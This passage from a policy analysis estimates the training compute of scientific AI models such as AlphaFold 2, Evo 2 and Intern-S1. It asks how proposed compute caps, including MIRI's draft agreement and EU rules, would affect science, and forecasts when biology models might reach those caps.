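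The final training run took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The earlier network may have taken as much again. It then predicted structures for about 350,000 protein sequences. Training cost about 7 × 10^11 FLOP per amino acid, and prediction should cost no more than that for a protein of similar length. If the proteins averaged 400 amino acids, the predictions took roughly

350,000 × 400 × (7 × 10^11) ≈ 1 × 10^20 FLOP

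Longer proteins take more compute per amino acid, so the true figure might be three times higher. Even then, the synthetic structures would add only a tenth to the final run's compute.

| What the count includes | AlphaFold 2's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Final training run only | 3 × 10^21 |
| Plus synthetic structures | 3.1 to 3.3 × 10^21 |
| Plus the earlier network | 6.1 to 6.3 × 10^21 |
| Plus one failed run or search of the same size | 9.1 to 9.3 × 10^21 |
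| Plus two | About 1.2 × 10^22 |

The last two rows are hypothetical, since developers rarely publish the compute they use on searches and failed runs. If that compute were included, AlphaFold 2 could cross the 10^22 FLOP threshold and need monitoring. Its developers would have had to repeat the final run more than 300 times to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

No proposal counts everything in the table. Aguirre's rules for his 10^27 cap exclude trial models that people look at and discard. The rules include the training of a larger model that supplies synthetic data, so the earlier AlphaFold network would probably count, even though it was about the same size as the final one. The European Commission would exclude that network as a parent model. MIRI's draft would include a large search, but it defines a training run as computation that optimises a model's parameters, so generating the synthetic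 structures wouldn't count.

Whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic structures would matter much more for a larger set. Assuming an average of 350 amino acids each, the 200 million structures that AlphaFold 2 has predicted would have taken about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 16 times as much as training the model. A small structure predictor whose developer had to generate that many examples and count the compute would pass the monitoring threshold before training began.

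Evo 2 allows a rough check at the other end of the scale. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* reports that training took several months on more than 2,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 2,048 H100s would perform the formula's total of 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP in 32 days. Over three months they would perform 6.3 × 10^24, nearly three times as much. The difference could come from lower utilisation, the smaller version of Evo 2, trial runs or repeated work. Even if a regulator counted all of that chip time, the total would be below 10^25 FLOP unless the chips had kept up the same pace for nearly five months.

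Counting rules matter most for xTrimoPGLM, because its estimated training compute is above 10^24 FLOP based on chip records but below it based on the formula. If failed and repeated work counted, it could become the third biology model above the threshold for MIRI's ban. Fine-tuning would be much less likely to bring it above the threshold. Apart from an unusual small robotics model, the largest fine-tuning run Heim and Koessler know of, relative to original training compute, used about 14%. Adding that share would bring xTrimoPGLM to 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

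### Whether science needs an exemption

Scientific models have little need of an exemption today from a cap at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, because they generally use far less compute than general-purpose models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts AlphaFold 2 below 10^23 operations, two orders of magnitude less than GPT-4, and explains that specialised models with high-quality data can perform very well on particular tasks with much less compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that specialised biology tools generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) also finds a gap of orders of magnitude.

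These works mainly use the gap between models' training compute and the thresholds to warn that compute rules will miss dangerous biology models. But the same gap means that a high cap would not restrict harmless models. This second point is weaker for a cap of 10^25 FLOP, because AlphaProof and Evo 2 are only about a factor of four below it.

Having no exemption for science is practical because nobody has to decide what counts as science, and a developer can't escape the cap by describing a general model as a medical one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took roughly this view in a March 2023 *Time* article, which *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes at length. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If he could write the laws himself, he might exempt AI trained solely for biology and biotechnology, as long as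 it was "not trained on text from the internet" and couldn't talk or plan. He would drop the exemption immediately if it complicated the ban.

The case for an exemption is much stronger at 10^24 FLOP. MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value, and it invites exemptions for particular activities in its draft. In 2024, Heim and Koessler called thresholds between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP very cautious and the most likely to cover models that turn out to be harmless. They were considering reporting and testing duties, and wrongly covering a harmless model does more damage when the rule is a ban.

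Raising the cap slightly wouldn't solve the problem. A limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would exempt Evo 2, ESM3 and, on the central estimate, AlphaProof. But the general language model DeepSeek V3 is only just above that limit, and estimates of training compute are often off by more than the gap between DeepSeek V3 and Evo 2. At this scale, compute doesn't reliably distinguish a DNA model from a capable chatbot, so a regulator who wants to allow one and ban the other has to look at what the model learned and what it can do.

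A high cap may also come down over time, as Yudkowsky wanted, to make up for more efficient training methods. Suppose officials cut it by a factor of three each year, the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI cites. Even if scientific models never grew, a cap that started at 10^25 would reach Evo 2's level in about 16 months, one that started at 10^26 in about three and a half years, and one that started at 10^27 in about five and a half. Supporters of a high cap can reply that it needn't fall so fast. Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on the rate of tightening, because better defences or a better understanding of the risks could justify leaving a threshold alone or even raising it. MIRI's restrictions on research should also reduce the need to lower its cap.

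MIRI's deeper objection to exempting science concerns models much more capable than today's. Its *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* considers an AI trained only on medical facts, with no information about people, programming or the wider world. MIRI thinks developers might be able to push such a model further than a general one before any warning signs appeared, perhaps far enough to cure cancer. But general intelligence helps solve some medical problems, so a model that kept getting better at medicine would eventually become more capable in general. MIRI would trust very few people to run such a project and would prefer that nobody try.

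This is a good reason to refuse a blanket exemption with no upper limit, but a weaker reason to refuse one for a model like Evo 2, which reads only DNA. Such a model already comes close to what MIRI describes as the safer design, because its training data contain no psychology, computer code or research papers. MIRI's draft would allow medical models above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, which is consistent with its objection if the exemptions are narrow and the supervising body can stop a training run.

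An exemption for AlphaProof would be harder to justify. Its network learned from code as well as mathematics, and MIRI lists programming and computer science among the subjects likely to make an AI dangerous sooner. It also searches ahead through possible steps, which is close to the planning that Yudkowsky wanted to exclude. An exemption for "science" would cover both AlphaProof and Evo 2, although the arguments for exempting a DNA model hardly apply to a system that reasons in a programming language.

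A biology model doesn't need general intelligence to help someone make a pathogen. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility that future biology models could identify new pathogens with little compute, and concludes that regulating such models will require other policies. An exemption would therefore have to leave room for safety tests, access controls or limits on training data. Smaller biology models might need the same measures, even though no compute cap would apply to them.

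## What would a cap do to science that relies on general language models?

A cap at 10^24 FLOP would stop companies from training new general language models as large as the ones many scientists use today. Researchers use these models to calculate, write code and search the literature. Some also train them further on scientific data, so the resulting scientific models depend on a large general training run. The MIRI draft agreement would let people keep using existing models, so science would mainly lose the improvements that new models would have brought.

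### Scientific models with a general base

About 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP of the training compute behind C2S-Scale, a cell-biology model from Google and Yale University, comes from Gemma 2 27B, the general language model it is built on. According to the van Dijk Lab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*, the developers turned measurements of gene activity into text by writing out each cell as a list of gene names, starting with the most active, and trained Gemma on more than 57 million human and mouse cells. The model can identify a cell's type in English or predict how the cell will respond to a change. It also generated a hypothesis about the behaviour of cancer cells that researchers have since confirmed in living cells, according to Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*.

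The added training took little compute. The developers mention a corpus of over a billion tokens, and one pass through a billion tokens takes

6 × (27 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP

An estimate based on the number of cells is higher. Processing each cell once as a list of 1,000 gene names, at one token per name, would take about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Many gene names probably take several tokens, which could raise the total to a few times 10^22 FLOP. Even then, the cell data would account for only about 2% of the model's compute.

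Intern-S1, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, needed far more. It answers questions about chemistry, biology, materials and other sciences, and can read molecular structures and signals such as seismic waves. Its developers report in *Intern-S1* (2025) that they started from Qwen3-235B, Alibaba's general language model, to make better use of their computing resources. They then continued its training on 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them scientific. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its parameters on each token:

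6 × (22 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Counting all 28 billion of Intern-S1's active parameters would give 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The lower figure is probably closer, because 6 billion of those parameters process images and most of the training used only text.

Whether a cap would allow models like these depends on whether the base model already exists and whether its compute counts toward the cap. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

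| | C2S-Scale 27B | Intern-S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the base model (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10^24 | About 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Compute of the added training (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10^20 to a few times 10^22 | 6.6 to 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MIRI draft, if the base predates the agreement | Allowed, perhaps with monitoring | Banned |
| MIRI draft, if someone must train a new base of the same size | Banned | Banned |
| A 10^24 cap that includes the base's compute | Banned | Banned |
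| A 10^25 cap that includes the base's compute | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU limit for modified models | Below it | Below it |

When someone modifies a model from before the agreement, the MIRI draft counts only the compute used in the new training run. C2S-Scale would therefore be legal, as would similar projects based on any open model that already exists. Intern-S1 would exceed the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP by a factor of six to eight, although anyone could keep using Qwen3, the model it is based on.

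A 10^24 cap that included the base's compute would be much harsher on small projects. It would prohibit even an afternoon's fine-tuning of Gemma 2, because Gemma 2's own training compute already exceeds the limit. But excluding the base's compute would let developers build up a large total in stages. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes the laboratory's next model, which started from Intern-S1 and trained on another 6 trillion tokens, using about 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Its total is around 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP when Qwen3 and Intern-S1 are included.

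MIRI's limit on post-training would push developers towards smaller base models. A run of 10^23 FLOP could train Qwen3-235B on about 760 billion tokens, less than a third of Intern-S1's scientific data. The same compute could train Qwen3-8B, the base of the smaller Intern-S1-mini, on 2.1 trillion tokens. Intern-S1's developers could have used most of their scientific data with the smaller base, but the model would have been less capable.

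An exemption for science would be risky for a model like Intern-S1-Pro, which improved on Intern-S1 in both general and scientific tasks. Its score rose from 86.0 to 93.1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 83.5 to 86.6 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If officials had exempted the training run because of its scientific purpose, they would also have allowed a better general model, which the cap is meant to prevent. C2S-Scale wouldn't need an exemption, as long as its base model already existed.

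### Galactica and the biology rule

Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released in 2022, is an early example of a model trained on mixed data that could fall outside the biology rule in President Biden's executive order. Epoch AI puts its training compute above 10^23 operations and notes that its data included two large biological databases, UniProt and RefSeq. But biological data made up less than half of the total, so Epoch AI concluded that the rule probably didn't cover it. Galactica came out a year before the order, so Meta wasn't trying to exploit this gap in the wording.

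Epoch AI calculates that a typical language model trained with 10^25 FLOP is trained on around ten trillion tokens. All 7 billion known protein sequences, at an average of 300 amino acids each, would come to about 2 trillion tokens, or a fifth of that. Epoch AI warns that a model trained on such a mixture of text and protein data might match or exceed smaller models that did have to be reported.

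C2S-Scale would not have been covered either, because nearly all the data behind it is ordinary text and the training on cell data alone took less than 10^23 operations. A cap on total compute, by contrast, applies whatever the data contain.

### What general models do for researchers

Scientists can use a general model without training one themselves, and many now do. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37% the year before. Only 27% thought they had adequate training in those tools.

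Some of the best evidence of what the models can do comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. The researchers gave the problems, without hints, to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as web search and a programming environment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, got 54%.

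These problems test only part of a physicist's work. Most involve adapting a known method to a new case, an exercise a supervisor might give a new research student. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists first have to construct theories, choose the right questions and turn them into calculations. Agents have not yet led a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

General language models have done much more in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues list the "dying percolation conjecture" and the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, among the open problems that agents have solved. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics. Only two years earlier, AlphaProof was solving problems from a competition for school students.

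Agents are weaker at explaining experimental data. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether they could propose the mechanism behind a pattern of observations. The best agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra. On one of the benchmark's two measures, it scored about 23 points below reference explanations on easy tasks and 32 points below on hard ones.

### What would remain and what would be lost

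Under the MIRI draft, physicists could keep using GPT-6 Astra for calculations for as long as OpenAI offered it. Open models would be safer to depend on, because no company could withdraw them. Scientists could also find better ways to use existing models, because the methods that Scher and colleagues list for restriction don't include prompting or anything else that leaves a model's parameters unchanged. For example, a laboratory could connect an old model to new databases, instruments or specialised models.

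However, better instructions alone may not achieve much. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* gave some agents written scientific guidance. Agents running two open models finished 10% to 18% faster, but their explanations didn't consistently improve.

A frozen model's knowledge would also go out of date. When Chandra and colleagues cut off internet access, Astra still answered 92% of the problems, which suggests it had memorised much of the physics literature. It couldn't have memorised papers published after its training, although it could search for them online.

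Developers could deal with this through post-training. Suppose a paper takes 10,000 tokens and the model has 22 billion active parameters, like Qwen3-235B. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the most MIRI's draft would allow without approval, would cover

10^22 / (6 × 22 × 10^9 × 10,000) ≈ 7.6 million papers

That is probably more than scientists publish in a year. For a closed model such as Astra, though, only the company that owns it could do the update.

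Science would mainly lose new general models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A cap at 10^24 would limit new models to about a quarter or a fifth of that. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference, but the draft's restrictions on research would slow their development. A cap at 10^27 would leave more room, since Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about half that much compute.

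How much science would lose depends on when the freeze began. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that agents had learned only in the previous few months to do many scientific tasks with little or no supervision. A freeze in late 2025, when MIRI published its draft, would probably have prevented much of this progress. Nobody can list the discoveries that a freeze today would prevent, but the past year suggests that the loss could be large.

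The loss might be smaller in sciences that depend on experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that testing ideas in the laboratory is still slow and expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. If a biology laboratory already has more hypotheses than it can test, a better model for generating them won't help much, though one that could pick out the most promising might. Mathematicians face less delay, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean.

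Scientists might also lose some existing models. MIRI's draft focuses on training because, as of August 2025, it wasn't clear that running existing models could substantially advance superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that rules would also have to cover use if running a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. That assessment of existing models predates the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Negotiators today might decide that some models are too capable for unrestricted use, and researchers would then lose tools they already rely on.

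### Would specialised models be enough?

A cap on general models would matter less if specialised ones could do most of the scientific work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues for more investment in what it calls natural law models, such as AlphaFold, Evo 2 and the weather model GenCast. These models learn from experimental data or physical simulations instead of mostly from text, and scientists often design their networks to reflect the process they are studying. They can be cheap to train. The institute estimates that GenCast cost around $10,000, although Evo 2's final training run would have cost about $10 million.

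The opposing view draws on the "bitter lesson" of machine learning, which is that general methods that can use more compute have repeatedly overtaken methods designed around expert knowledge of one field. If this continues, large language models will eventually do what AlphaFold and GenCast do now, and a cap would stop developers from training the models that could replace them.

The Institute for Progress replies that specialised models can save lives now, while it is still unclear whether general ones will live up to their promise. It adds that general models would need the same scientific datasets, so money spent collecting them wouldn't be wasted. These are good reasons to fund specialised models today, but they don't show that such models would be enough under a cap that lasted for decades, as MIRI's might, and the institute itself leaves open the possibility that general models will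 prove better.

The direct evidence is mixed. *Intern-S1-Pro* compares its model with a smaller language model trained on the same biological data, although the data had been rewritten in more fluent English for the larger model. The larger model did better on 17 of 21 tasks, with an average score of 52 against 39. This suggests that a larger general base helps, but the smaller model was also a language model, so the comparison doesn't show that Intern-S1-Pro could replace Evo 2 or ESM3.

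The same developers also tested large general models without that specialised training. On a benchmark of DNA, RNA and protein tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 10 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12, while Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5. Newer general models may do better, but the gap supports the institute's point about data. C2S-Scale's developers similarly report that it outperformed both specialised single-cell models and general language models, which suggests that combining a general base with scientific data can work better than either alone.

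Many scientific tasks need both general language models and specialised models. *AI for Biologists* explains that an agent using existing software can't predict the structure of an unfamiliar protein without AlphaFold or a similar model. Once it has the structure, the agent can compare it with known proteins, relate it to mutations and plan experiments. Biomni, an agent for biologists, already uses specialised models this way, though independent tests have found that current agents are unreliable on realistic analyses.

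Under a cap, structural biologists and weather forecasters could keep improving their specialised models and use existing general models to operate them. Mathematicians would have fewer alternatives, because their recent breakthroughs came from general models, and a new specialised system on the scale of AlphaProof would probably exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP if the compute used for its search counted.

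## How fast is scientific training compute growing, and when could it reach the caps?

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest biological language models has grown by a factor of about 3.7 a year since 2021. If the record had kept rising at that rate after Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, a biology model would have passed 10^25 FLOP around April 2026. No specialised scientific model with known training compute had done so by December 2026, and Evo 2 still holds the record in biology. Several clusters open to scientists could perform 10^25 FLOP in a few weeks, so chips aren't the obstacle at that level.

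### Epoch AI's trend study

Epoch AI measured growth separately for biological language models and for specialised models such as structure predictors. It included only models that were among the four largest in their group at release, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones.

Growth by the same factor every year appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Epoch AI fitted each group with one straight line and then with two lines joined at a bend, trying every month as the date of the bend. In both groups, the bent line fitted better and showed slower growth after the bend. Epoch AI then repeated the fits using only the largest model at each date, and again using the ten largest. The ranges in brackets come from refitting the trend to 1,000 random resamples of the data.

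| Models kept at each date | Language models: bend | Yearly growth since | Specialised models: bend | Yearly growth since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest only | May 2021 | 4.0 times (2.0 to 7.5) | December 2020 | 2.3 times (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Four largest | May 2021 | 3.7 times (2.0 to 6.0) | May 2022 | 2.2 times (1.1 to 7.4) |
| Ten largest | September 2021 | 2.7 times (0.7 to 8.3) | December 2022 | 4.3 times (0.3 to 22) |

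The fit is weak. With ten models at each date, specialised models appear to grow faster than language models, which reverses the main result. The ranges in that row also include factors below 1, so compute might have been shrinking. Epoch AI prefers to use the four largest models because the single largest gives only 11 data points per group, while the ten largest include models far from the frontier. Using four is a sensible compromise, but it leaves very little data. Each line had to cover at least five models, so the recent growth rate for language models is based on at most 13 models.

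The slowdown itself is not certain. Epoch AI compared the straight and bent lines using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity. The bent line scored better by about 2 points for language models and 7 for specialised ones, but the straight line did better in some of the resamples. Epoch AI searched the literature systematically only from 2020 onwards and included older models only if they were already well known, which could distort the estimated growth rate before the bend.

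### Why other estimates are much higher

In January 2024, Epoch AI reported that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown 8 to 10 times a year, based on 46 models from 2018 to 2023. Because the models varied so much in size, Epoch removed the smallest 20%, 30% or 40% from each year and fitted one straight line to the rest, which gave growth rates of 8.7 to 10.4 times a year.

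More than half of those six years came before the slowdown that Epoch AI later dated to May 2021, so a single trend line through the whole period mixes the early boom with the slower growth that followed. Villalobos and Atanasov describe the same pattern, with rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and a slowdown afterwards. The earlier study also combined structure predictors and language models in one trend, so a shift towards language models, which use far more compute, would have looked like growth. The later study is therefore a better basis for forecasts from 2025 onwards.

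*Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has since repeated the high figure. It estimates that training compute at the frontier grows by a factor of 9.4 a year, using a January 2026 version of Epoch AI's dataset. Its trend for dataset size follows the five models with the largest datasets in each year from 2017 to 2024. If it treats compute the same way, its growth figure also includes the boom years.

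Their own data give a rough check. The number of chips in the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year and the training time by 1.9, for a combined factor of 4.6. NVIDIA's main AI chips became about 1.5 times faster each year between the V100 of 2017 and the H100 of 2022. Multiplying the three factors gives compute growth of about 7 times a year. The runs with the most chips weren't always the longest, so the true figure could be lower still.

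### When the trend would reach each cap

The time needed to reach a cap depends on how far away it is and on the yearly growth factor:

years = log(cap ÷ current compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

A cap of 10^25 FLOP is 4.44 times Evo 2's 2.25 × 10^24. At 3.7 times a year:

log(4.44) ÷ log(3.7) ≈ 1.14 years

That comes to April 2026, counting from February 2025. The table gives the dates for Epoch AI's central estimate and both ends of its range.

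| Cap (FLOP) | At 6.0 times a year | At 3.7 times a year | At 2.0 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | December 2025 | April 2026 | April 2027 |
| 10^26 | April 2027 | January 2028 | August 2030 |
| 10^27 | July 2028 | October 2029 | December 2033 |

The dates are less certain for higher caps, with the fastest and slowest growth rates giving dates 16 months apart at 10^25 and more than five years apart at 10^27. The calculation also assumes that Evo 2 was on the trend. If its training compute was unusually high for its time, the dates are too early.

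The table omits the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP because ESM3 and Evo 2 have already passed it. With continued growth, more models would reach that cap, including some that set no records. At 3.7 times a year, training compute would grow from xTrimoPGLM's 6 × 10^23 FLOP, as estimated by the formula, to the cap in about five months.

Training compute is growing faster for general models. Epoch AI projects growth of 4.6 times a year for the largest training runs in all of AI, so the gap between them and the largest biology models would widen by about a quarter each year. The first model it estimates to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in the same month as Evo 2. On the central trend, biology models would reach that level almost three years later. Many general models would have passed it by then, since Epoch AI's median projection is around 30 notable models above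 that level at the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If growth continued, biology models would eventually reach a fixed cap, though they might never reach one that rose with the frontier.

### Structure predictors

AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024 and took somewhere between 1 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP to train. On Epoch AI's central estimate, training compute grows more slowly for specialised models than for language models, so structure predictors would take much longer to reach the caps. The table applies growth of 2.2 times a year to two estimates of AlphaFold 3's training compute. It also includes ESMFold2, released in May 2026, counting the compute of the language model inside it.

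| Starting point | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 at 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 | 2038 |
| AlphaFold 3 at 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 | 2037 |
| ESMFold2 at 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 | 2036 |

These dates are little more than illustrations, because Epoch AI's range for growth in the training compute of specialised models runs from 1.1 to 7.4 times a year. Starting from the lower AlphaFold 3 estimate, a structure predictor would pass 10^25 FLOP in 2027 at the fastest rate and in 2092 at the slowest. The central estimate still suggests that a cap at 10^25 FLOP or above would not affect structure prediction for several years, and that the MIRI draft's ban could apply to it before 2030.

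### Weather and materials

The training compute of weather models shows little sign of growth. Pangu-Weather took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 2022, and FourCastNet 3 took at most about 1.2 × 10^23 in 2025. That is an increase of around a third each year, but the estimates are so rough that the true change could be zero. Astra, one of the leading models of 2026, used less than a tenth as much compute as GraphCast four years earlier. If the compute of the largest weather models did grow by a third each year from FourCastNet 3's upper estimate, it would reach 10^25 FLOP around 2040.

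Training compute for materials models has grown quickly from a very low starting point. CHGNet took about 9 × 10^19 FLOP in 2023, eqV2 took 4 × 10^21 in 2024 and UMA-L took 2 to 3 × 10^22 in 2025. Three models, two of them from Meta, are too few for a forecast. The biggest jump, from CHGNet to eqV2, was also a move from a university group to a large company, and that move can't easily be repeated. A model would still need at least 300 times UMA-L's training compute to reach 10^25 FLOP.

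### What happened in 2026

The central trend implies that the largest biology model of December 2026 should have used about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Evo 2 used a tenth of that. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI's 2026 survey of 1,196 models, reports training compute of up to around 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2 is also the largest of the 150 biology models with compute figures in Ruiz Serra and colleagues' data. Outside biology, AlphaProof used an estimated 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, only slightly more than Evo 2.

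One of the year's main releases fell well short of the training compute record. In May, Biohub (2026) published ESMFold2 together with ESMC, the protein language model it depends on. Training the largest ESMC took about a tenth of the compute used for Evo 2.

The faster growth rates have been the least accurate. At 9.4 times a year, a biology model would have passed 10^25 FLOP in October 2025 and 10^26 by now. Ruiz Serra and colleagues warn that some frontier biology models could approach or exceed the AI Act's 10^25 threshold within a relatively short time, but under their growth rate this would have happened before they published. Epoch AI's low estimate of 2.0 times a year could still be right about 10^25, since it puts the crossing in 2027. But it also implies a model of almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, and nobody has announced one.

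Record-setting models arrive unevenly, so a single new one can greatly change the average growth rate. When it was described in July 2023, xTrimoPGLM had used more training compute than any other biology model. Evo 2 used 3.75 times as much 19 months later, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year. If Evo 2 still holds the record, the average since July 2023 has fallen to about 1.5 times a year. A 10^25 FLOP run published in January 2027 would raise it to 2.2 times a year.

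Some developers may also have trained larger models without announcing them. The surveys don't cover all of 2026, papers often appear months after training ends, and drug companies publish little about their internal models. Still, no one has announced a model larger than Evo 2 in 22 months, and a real slowdown is a more likely explanation than secrecy. Developers that spend tens of millions of dollars on a model usually want people to know about it, though drug companies are the most likely exception.

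Developers may also have less reason to build record-sized models. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, experts described recent progress as continued refinement, with purpose-built tools still outperforming large foundation models on specific tasks.

If growth now resumed at 3.7 times a year from Evo 2's level, the record would reach 10^25 FLOP in January 2028, 10^26 in late 2029 and 10^27 in August 2031. Each date is almost two years later than in the original forecast. At 2.0 times a year, the dates would be early 2029, mid-2032 and 2035.

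These dates assume a fixed cap. If officials cut the cap by a factor of three each year to offset better training methods, while the training compute of biology models grew 3.7-fold a year, the ratio between the two would shrink 11-fold annually. Starting from December 2026, the largest biology model would reach an initial cap of 10^26 FLOP in mid-2028 and an initial cap of 10^27 FLOP about a year later. For the high caps, the rate of tightening therefore matters about as much as the growth of the models.

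A biology model could also pass 10^25 FLOP without a large scientific training run. Epoch AI includes the base model's training compute in its count, so if a laboratory fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on protein data, the resulting biology model would total about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of which Meta used to train on text. Whether this counted as science reaching the cap would depend on the counting rules, not on growth in scientific computing.

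### Is there enough hardware?

An H100 chip has a top speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A cluster of 10,000 running at 40% utilisation would perform

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

and would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table applies the same calculation to clusters that scientists use or plan to use, treating every chip as an H100. Newer chips would be faster.

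| Cluster | Chips | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub before its expansion | About 1,000 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| Evo 2's training cluster | 2,048 | 5 months | 4 years | 39 years |
| MareNostrum 5, Spain | 4,480 | 2 months | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| Biohub's plan for 2028 | 10,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| Jupiter, Germany | 23,536 | 12 days | 4 months | 3.4 years |

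The Arc Institute and NVIDIA could have reached 10^25 FLOP by training for about five months on the machines they already had. A run of 10^26 FLOP would require months on one of the largest public supercomputers or on a cluster the size of Biohub's planned one. None of these clusters could perform 10^27 FLOP in a reasonable time.

Biohub has the clearest plans among organisations devoted to biology. Its *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology* promises "frontier-level compute power" for building a unified model of the cell. Particle.news' *Zuckerbergs Make Biohub Their Main Philanthropy, Putting AI–Biology at the Center* reports that Biohub will increase its computing capacity tenfold, to 10,000 chips by 2028, which implies it had about 1,000 at the time of the announcement. The 10,000 chips would be enough for one run of 10^25 FLOP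 a month if Biohub used them for nothing else, but its researchers will share them among many projects.

Governments own some of the largest supercomputers available to scientists. In the United States, Berkeley Lab's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery* (2026) describes OPAL, a project whose team plans to use the Department of Energy's supercomputers and automated laboratories to produce very large biological datasets and train foundation models on them. The department's Aurora supercomputer sustained about 10^19 FLOP/s while training the weather model AERIS. At that speed, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 11 days and 10^26 in less than four months.

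Ruiz Serra and colleagues examined 70 European computing centres and concluded that many countries could train the most demanding biology models. Their benchmark was ProtBERT-BFD, which used 1,024 chips, the most of any model in their data on chip counts. But ProtBERT-BFD needed far less compute than Evo 2, so the times in the table are a stricter test. Jupiter and MareNostrum 5 both pass it at 10^25. Ruiz Serra and colleagues also note that private companies own some of the European clusters, such as the energy company Eni's HPC6 in Italy, and may not open them to public research.

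Access to compute is a bigger problem than the total supply. According to Ruiz Serra and colleagues, the median biology model from industry took 9 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about 250 times more than the median university model. Across all developers, the typical biology model trained on four chips for five days. But recorded AI clusters in the United States have a combined top speed of around 10^22 operations per second, which at 40% utilisation would produce 10^25 FLOP in about 40 minutes. Most owners of those chips use them for something other than specialised science. Google DeepMind could probably cross 10^25 FLOP most easily, because doing so would take only about four times the chip time it spent on AlphaProof's main training phase.

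Money is a tighter limit at the higher caps. At the price per operation of Evo 2's $10 million training run, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $44 million, 10^26 about $440 million and 10^27 about $4.4 billion. Cheaper chips will lower these costs, but a 10^27 FLOP run would still be extremely expensive for a scientific project.

Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announces a joint commitment of $1.8 billion, the largest so far for producing biological data for AI. It includes more than $500 million over five years from the Department of Energy for measurement, modelling and computation, and $300 million from Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta for datasets and the technology to create them. It also counts data that the National Institutes of Health had already paid for. The partners plan to spend much of the money on laboratory measurements, but even if they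 could spend all $1.8 billion on a single training run at Evo 2's price per FLOP, they would get about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half the 10^27 cap.

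## Do data and performance give scientific models reason to grow that large?

Scientists can get enough chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but a run that large makes sense only if there is enough data and the model is better at something useful. By the rule of thumb for text models, all known protein sequences would support a run of about 10^24 FLOP, and public DNA sequences would support one above 10^25. Protein structure prediction has improved steadily with model size, but mid-sized models predict the effects of mutations as well as larger ones or better.

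### How much compute the data could support

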